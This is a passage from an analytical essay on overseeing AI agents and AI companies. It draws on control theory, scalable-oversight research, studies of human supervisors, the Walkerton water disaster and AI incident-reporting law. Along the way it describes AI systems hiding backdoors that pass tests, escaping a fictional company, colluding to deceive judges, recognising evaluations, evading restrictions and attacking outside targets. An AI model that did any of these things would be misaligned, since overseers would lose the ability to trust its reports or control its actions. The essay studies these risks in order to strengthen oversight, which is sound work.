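In a simple enough setting, extra intelligence gives no advantage. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then adding 5 − *k* whenever the opponent adds *k*, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Anyone who knows this and goes first can beat any opponent, however intelligent. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game, and found that more capable models did better only until they discovered the winning strategy.

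Leveson recommends something similar for software in general. Physical limits used to keep machines fairly simple, but engineers can easily write a program whose behaviour nobody can work out for all conditions. She calls this the curse of flexibility, and thinks engineers must impose on software the discipline that nature imposes on physical parts. For an AI agent, they could allow only a short list of commands, clear its memory between tasks and cut its network connection. Overseers could then list most of what the agent can do.

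Restricting an agent's tools again makes it less useful, because companies want agents for open-ended work, such as finding out why a service has failed, where nobody can list the necessary commands in advance. Tool restrictions also do little to limit the effects of an agent's advice. If an engineer copies a command from an AI system with no network access and runs it, the system has affected the network anyway.

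### AI assistants for weaker overseers

Overseers who need a system's full abilities can instead get help in judging its work. Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, often with the help of AI. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with a weaker model answering alone.

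According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments with human and AI judges have found that consultancy leads to less accurate judgements than debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human experts, judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An ordinary assistant is under no such requirement to defend wrong answers, so this comparison may overstate the advantage of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this requirement from consultancy, uses one model as a critic of the proposed answer, and still reports a benefit from debate.

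Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and gave the models Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. In Elo's system, a player whose opponent is rated *g* points higher wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

A player 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. But a 400-point gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, because general ability may help one side more than the other. The table shows the success rates that Engels and colleagues predict for oversight of a system whose general ability is 400 points above the overseer's.

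| Game | What happens | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An overseer looks for a hidden fault that passes a program's tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

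Debate's 51.7% looks much the best, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success falls further as the gap widens. These figures are predictions from straight lines fitted to the results. The one for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games themselves, where even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The games were also simple, and the researchers had told the models to misbehave. A model that plays an escaping AI badly in a story might be better or worse at a real escape.

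More encouragingly, more capable overseers did better in Wargames and one version of Debate, while more capable opponents did not. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of oversight where this is the case.

They also studied oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that, between equally capable models, the game favours the overseer by 400 points, and that the system to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the first trusted model. The formula gives these results:

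| Stages | Overseer's rating in each game, relative to its opponent | Chance per stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Equal | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 ahead | 85% | 27% |

Four stages are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. If the game gave the overseer no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single stage would be best.

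New generations of AI add more stages. If oversight of each generation had a 10% chance of failing permanently, the chance that it had never failed would drop below half by the seventh generation. This assumes that the failures are independent.

Companies do not appear to rely on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also finds no research on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI can produce. Developers do use AI in simpler ways. For example, Anthropic had Claude review millions of transcripts.

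### Whether delegation meets the model condition

Leveson argues that software that only advises a human controller still controls the process indirectly, so it must contain a model of the process. If a human overseer uses an AI assistant to help judge a stronger system, the requirement to have an adequate model of that system therefore moves to the assistant. The overseer then needs a model of the assistant, especially of when it is likely to be wrong.

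This can still be an improvement, because the assistant may be much easier to model. If overseers plant 100 faults in a program and the assistant finds 95, they learn roughly how often it misses faults of that kind, but not how often it would miss faults that only a more capable system would think of. The assistant might also share the system's blind spots or cooperate with it. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

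The system could also give its overseers a model of itself by predicting its own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models from three families estimated their probability of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks. All overestimated how often they would succeed, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would get right. An overseer could correct for a consistent overestimate. But these were older models that answered without long reasoning, and a model that can predict its programming failures may still be unable or unwilling to predict its misconduct.

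With some checks, an overseer does not need a model of the AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person accept an answer only after it has passed checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. The person has to understand the checks but not the AI. Mathematicians can likewise accept an AI-written proof without understanding the AI when proof-checking software has verified every step. They must still make sure that the theorem means what they intended. Nobody has a similarly exact statement of what it means for an agent's work to be harmless.

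### How well people predict AI behaviour

Most people build their model of an AI system by watching what it gets right and wrong, then guessing what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but the AI models did not always match their expectations. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Presumably, the more capable models' impressive answers led people to trust them with questions that the models got wrong.

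Newer models are much more capable but still fail where people would not expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on every repeated try, their average fell to 85.8%.

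A model is less likely to get several answers in a row right than to get one right. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But people do not usually expect someone who has just counted some mugs correctly to miscount them on the next try. An overseer who expects the same of an AI system will treat one success as better evidence of reliability than it is.

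Kelly and colleagues probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because they kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during development. Questions with images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions. An overseer could use that pattern to predict where models are likely to fail.

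People can also predict some very complex systems well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practice with feedback, the participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Popowski and colleagues expected them to succeed only if the algorithm followed a concept that people would think of, that formed a single idea, and that the algorithm applied much as a person would.

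Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the others, where guessing would give 50%. The complexity of the calculation mattered little. People could predict how GPT-4o, a large language model, ranked posts by writing quality, but not a ranking based on a simple count of the odd digits in each post's like and view totals.

This is good evidence that a coarse model of an AI system can predict its behaviour. But 85% would be far too low for a constraint that must always hold, and none of the algorithms was trying to mislead anyone. The participants also predicted best when the algorithm judged posts as they would. An overseer who predicts an agent's behaviour by asking what a sensible colleague would do is using a similar model, which will fail when the agent stops acting that way.

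### Supervising an agent that usually succeeds

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so they had the means to find the silent faults.

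They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Those who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

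Participants did better in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, but their confidence was no better at predicting whether they were right. A visible failure may have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are too small to be more than weak evidence, but they suggest that a single success can make people relax.

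Research on older kinds of automation gives reason to expect this. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the task and follow what is happening, yet they must take over when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them closely. Experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

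Mitchell and colleagues add that if tired overseers approve flawed work and the developer trains the next model on those approvals, that model may learn to produce more flawed work. They recommend pauses at important decisions, rotation of overseers and regular practice of the underlying skills. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation.

There is still little direct evidence about people who oversee AI agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies with artificial tasks or conceptual arguments. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is one of these controlled studies, and professional reviewers who are accountable for the code might be more careful than its participants.

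Part of the problem may be in how agents present their work. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent that operated a computer missed small errors with serious effects when they were given a long display of every step. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster. Even with a better display, though, overseers still have to know what counts as an error.

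### How quickly a model goes out of date

Overseers who have learned how one AI system behaves may have to start again with the next. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked outsiders, although Mythos 5 often had. An overseer who expected the two to behave alike would have greatly overestimated how often Mythos 5.1 would attack. An increase in attacks would be just as easy to miss.

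Studies of AI systems go out of date in the same way. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in May and June 2026 with the help of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others. By the time they published the results in November, the most consistent model was GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If a developer releases a new version every three months and overseers need two months to learn how it behaves, their model of the system will be up to date only a third of the time.

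Some parts of a process model stay accurate longer than others. Overseers' knowledge of an agent's habits may be wrong after an upgrade, but an agent without permission to write to a database will still lack it after the upgrade, until someone changes the permission. The new version may be better at getting around this restriction or persuading someone to remove it, so overseers have to retest the restriction as well.

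It also makes sense for overseers to start their model of a new release at "unknown", as in Leveson's analysis of TCAS. They could give the new version few permissions at first and add more as they learn how it behaves. The previous version's record would help them decide what to test, but it would not count as a test of the new version.

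## Whether institutions can meet the observability and model conditions

The process a regulator controls is the company that runs an AI system. The regulator rarely observes the system directly and gets most of its information from the company. Leveson holds that higher levels of control need broader and less detailed models than lower ones. On that view, a regulator needs to know whether the company would notice an agent doing something dangerous and whether anyone there would stop it, but not what a particular agent did on a given day.

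### What an institution can see and know

An institution observes through people, forms and meetings, so a fact can reach the institution without reaching anyone who could act on it. Its process model is spread across its rules, its files and the minds of its staff, and these parts can contradict each other.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen show how hard it is to observe even a small organisation. They imagine a few people inside a company who study incidents and recommend changes, and ask whether the company's managers can control this group. They suggest describing the group's state by its values, motivation and competence. An audit would typically check whether the group follows its instructions, which reveals little about any of the three. The managers can also look at the quality of the group's reports and compare it with that of similar groups elsewhere. Wahlström and Rollenhagen still find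 it "very doubtful" that the managers can observe the group's state, though a simpler model of the group would help. The managers also need some way to weigh the number of reports against their quality, and the effort is wasted if nobody acts on the reports.

A regulator has the same difficulty with a company of thousands, and sees far less of it than the managers do.

### Whether organisations are controllers at all

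Lintern and Kugler, in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, doubt that the engineer's idea of control fits organisations. They object that Leveson's hierarchy, in which instructions go down and reports come up, is too formal and rational a picture of how people work. They draw on the management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who think organisations stay safe through mindfulness, meaning constant alertness to small signs of trouble and a readiness to defer to whoever knows most. When two American railways merged in 1996, managers imposed new procedures without understanding the details of the work, which appears to have led to several accidents.

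Lintern and Kugler also point out that a controller can identify a hazard and still adjust the wrong thing. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted heavy locks to cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings pilot used such a door to lock out his colleague and crashed the aircraft.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) had already replied to part of this. The paper uses "control" to mean more than a military chain of command. Policies, shared values and an organisation's culture also control behaviour, though indirectly, and managers can change them.

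This reply uses the word "control" very broadly. If every influence on behaviour counts as control, we learn little about whether an agency can do its job by calling it a controller. But an agency that wants to prevent harm, whether by order or by persuasion, still has to find out what is happening and predict what its intervention will do, so the observability and model conditions apply however we define control. The cockpit door case is itself an argument for the model condition. Mindful managers, who stay close to operations and listen to experts, meet both conditions informally.

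### How Ontario lost sight of its water

Neither condition was met in Walkerton, the Ontario town whose water system Leveson uses to illustrate a safety control structure. Between 8 and 12 May 2000, 134 mm of rain fell on the town of 4,800 people and washed bacteria from manure on a nearby farm into Well 5. The well drew water from only five to eight metres down, through fractured rock with little soil above it. More than 2,300 people fell ill and seven died.

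The manager of the town's utility answered to elected commissioners. Ontario's environment ministry approved the wells and inspected the utility, and a local health unit could warn people to boil their water. Until 1996, government laboratories tested most towns' water and reported bad results to the authorities as well as the utility.

That year the province stopped this testing to save money, and private laboratories took over. They had no legal duty to tell anyone but the customer about a bad result. A provincial guideline asked laboratories to report such results, but the ministry sent advice on this only to towns that requested it, according to *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002). The laboratory Walkerton was using in May 2000 had never heard of the guideline. According to Leveson, it considered test results confidential.

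Leveson describes other losses of feedback. The province dropped *E. coli* from the tests in its own drinking water surveillance programme in 1996 and closed the programme the next year. In June 1998 the town council wrote to the province's premier to ask for testing to resume, and got no reply.

The ministry also had fewer people to look for problems. Leveson reports that it lost 42 percent of its budget and 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored, tested, inspected and enforced. A speech in Canada's House of Commons in June 2000, reproduced on openparliament.ca, gives nearly the same figures. O'Connor puts the staff loss lower, at more than 750 employees, or over 30 percent, and notes that the budget had already shrunk between 1992 and 1995.

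On 17 May the laboratory told the utility's manager, but not the health unit, that samples taken on 15 May were badly contaminated. The unit began to investigate an outbreak on 19 May and contacted the manager four times over two days. He withheld the results to hide that he had been running another well without chlorine. The unit warned residents on 21 May, two days before it received the results. O'Connor concludes that a legal duty to report would have brought the warning forward to 19 May at the latest. This would very likely have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, but probably none of the deaths.

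Even prompt laboratory reports would have come late, since people had been drinking contaminated water from about 12 May and a test takes at least a day. Bacteria use up chlorine, so continuous monitoring of the remaining chlorine at the well would have shown the contamination as it arrived. O'Connor finds that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak.

### Officials with an outdated picture

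As officials received less information, they kept acting on assumptions that had once been true. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a health minister who has received no reports of bad water and so believes the town's water is better than it is. A lack of reports was a fairly good sign when government laboratories did the testing, but after 1996 it could equally mean that a laboratory had found bacteria and told only the utility.

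The town council assumed that the utility's commissioners were overseeing the water supply. Leveson says they had done so in the early years but came to concern themselves mainly with finance, and the council did not notice the change. In 1998 a ministry inspection found that *E. coli* had been turning up in treated water. The commissioners accepted the manager's promise to fix the problem. The council left the matter to the commissioners, and the local health inspector filed the report, assuming that the ministry would follow it up. When the outbreak came two years later, the ministry had not scheduled another inspection.

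The ministry's model of Well 5 was also outdated. Its officials recognised in the late 1970s that surface water could contaminate the well, but approved it without special conditions. From 1994 the ministry's guidelines called for continuous monitors at wells of this type, yet nobody checked which existing wells needed them. The old documents recording the risk had become hard to find, and the inspectors treated Well 5 as secure.

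The loss of feedback certainly made the agencies' oversight harder, but Dulac and colleagues go too far in writing that it made effective oversight impossible. Between January and April 2000, the laboratory Walkerton was then using notified the ministry five times that it had found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting in. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not inform the health unit. Several of the ministry's local officers did not know that *E. coli* could kill.

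Inspectors were already missing problems before the deepest cuts. The utility's staff had been inventing chlorine readings for more than twenty years. Inspectors missed the practice in 1991, 1995 and 1998 because nobody had told them to examine the daily records thoroughly, which O'Connor thinks would have exposed it. Restoring the lost reports would have helped Ontario only if the people receiving them understood them.

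### What AI developers have to report

Developers of the most capable AI models now have legal duties to report incidents, which Ontario's private laboratories did not have. The main ones come from the EU's AI Act, the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, and SB 53, a 2025 California law.

| Source of the duty | What the developer reports | To whom | How soon |
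|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
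| SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and is due to apply from January 2027.

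Most of these duties begin only once something has gone badly wrong. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Few of the AI rules require the kind of early warning a laboratory gives when it finds bacteria in a water sample, which lets the authorities act before anyone is ill. In one important exception, SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Claude Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project in July 2026 would probably not have qualified under either rule, since it injured nobody and its target was not the developer.

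California's 15-day reporting deadline also runs from discovery. In August 2026 Anthropic found a serious incident that had happened in January, so a company can meet the deadline and still report something seven months old. A regulator that wants timely feedback has to consider how quickly companies find incidents as well as how quickly they report them.

The quarterly summaries could give earlier warning, because they cover models that a company uses internally and may not have released. Their value depends on who writes them and what information the writers use. Carlucci and colleagues found no public account of who in a company prepares these summaries or reports incidents, what feedback those people receive, or what model of the system they use. They also note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight, so two companies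 could assess the same behaviour differently and both believe they had complied.

Employees can also inform regulators. On 20 May 2000, an anonymous caller from Walkerton's utility told the environment ministry about the test results, three days before the health unit received them. The ministry asked the utility's manager, who was evasive. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but such a report is useful only if the agency that receives it can check the claim without relying on what the company says.

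### Access, and the expertise to use it

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers to check for itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model through a software connection or its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

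California relies much more on what companies write. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to give evaluators any particular access. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalties give companies a reason to report truthfully what they know, but not to find out more.

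Britain and the United States founded their government AI institutes without giving them a legal right to demand access to models. The institutes have relied on agreements with developers, which can provide deep access, including to models before release and with some safeguards removed. An institute with this access may understand a model better than any regulator does, but it depends on the developer's goodwill and cannot order a change.

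The EU's code goes further and commits companies to independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models. It exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed, and companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them leads to less scrutiny.

Reports also need a competent reader. In California they go to an office that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It may hire specialists, but a summary stating that a model "showed no concerning behaviour in testing" means little to a reader who doesn't know that models can recognise tests. Walkerton's commissioners were in a similar position when they received the inspection report. O'Connor expected them to know enough to ask the right questions, or else to pay an independent consultant,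 though he did not expect them to be water engineers. The European Commission can appoint experts for this purpose, provided that officials realise when they need one.

### Slow rules and delegated control

Rules can lag years behind AI. In 2004 Leveson was already worried about technologies that reached the market within two or three years and might be obsolete within five. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems will first apply in December 2027, 80 months later. A developer that released a model every four months would release 20 in that time.

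Lawmakers have responded with Leveson's remedy for delay, delegating control to a lower level. Under SB 53, each large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The developer can revise the framework to keep up with changes in the technology, as long as it publishes the reasons for any material change within 30 days. But the developer also sets the limits, measures whether it has kept to them and reports the result, so the regulator's view of the process can be no more accurate than the developer's own feedback.

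Delegating safely also requires clear priorities and feedback from below. Leveson shows that the United States Air Force had little of either before a typing error led to the loss of a Milstar satellite in 1999. The Air Force was moving from detailed oversight of its contractors to what it called "insight" while cutting staff, and it had no detailed plan for the change. Its programme office had nobody permanently assigned to the launch vehicle's software, which it considered mature and stable.

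An engineer at the main contractor mistyped a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The contractor's quality assurance staff had to check only that the form approving the constants had all the proper signatures, and it did. Tests just before launch showed a sign of the error, but the people who noticed it had no formal way to reach those who would have understood it, so they used voicemail and email. An overseer who checked only whether the approval process was complete would have found nothing wrong.

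### The record of aircraft certification

Aircraft certification is a fairer test of delegation because delegation there has gone on for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Leveson says manufacturers play the major role in aircraft safety, while the FAA checks that they are doing it properly.

From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Delegation isn't solely responsible for this overall record, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep aircraft safe, but it was at least compatible with exceptional safety.

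It also failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command and relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

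Part of the FAA had an outdated model of MCAS. The specialists who decided what training pilots needed believed that it operated only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds. The specialists' report on training did not mention MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these specialists, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Like the health unit in Walkerton, the FAA had asked people who knew the facts and received a misleading answer.

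In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical design features until the agency itself had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people would react. The FAA can still leave most of the detailed work to the manufacturer, but it has to build its own model of the part where a wrong assumption would be most dangerous.

AI regulators could copy this, but aviation has advantages they lack. An approved aircraft design stays much the same for years, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. Independent investigators use flight recorders to examine crashes, and their findings have accumulated for generations. By the time an AI regulator has studied one model in similar depth, the developer may have replaced it.

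### Overseeing the company instead of the model

Walkerton offers some support for the view that institutions can oversee a company's process without understanding its technology in detail. A duty to report bad samples, a review of old permits and a monitor at the well would each have helped, and none required a minister to understand how bacteria travel through rock. An AI regulator could similarly ask who at a company may stop an AI model, when they last practised it, and how long it took from the first alert. It could also have an inspector trigger an alert without warning and time the response. Officials would need a model of the company for these checks, but not of the billions of numbers inside its AI.

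The opposing view is that such oversight can confirm that everyone followed the procedure and still miss the actual state of the system. The signatures on the Milstar form, for example, were in order. A developer could run every test in its framework, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model that passed because it recognised the tests. Asking for more reports would not help if the developer itself had been misled.

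Both views are right about different constraints. Ontario's ministry could regulate water by procedure because scientists had already found a simple measurement that indicates whether water is safe. It required at least 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre after 15 minutes of contact, which an inspector could check with a test kit without relying on the utility's records. Some facts about an AI company are equally checkable, such as which systems an agent can reach and whether its logs are complete. But regulators have no such measurement for what a model is disposed to do, so they depend on the developer's research or on outside experts with enough access to do their own.

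Institutions can still require protection that works without that measurement. Leveson notes that automatic monitoring with shutoff valves would have limited the harm at Walkerton even with the operators the town had. The equivalent for an AI agent is a live monitor that blocks dangerous actions and halts the agent if the monitor itself stops working. An inspector can test the halt by switching the monitor off. Testing the blocking is harder, because the inspector has to know which actions are dangerous, and a capable agent may find one that neither the inspector nor the company has thought of.
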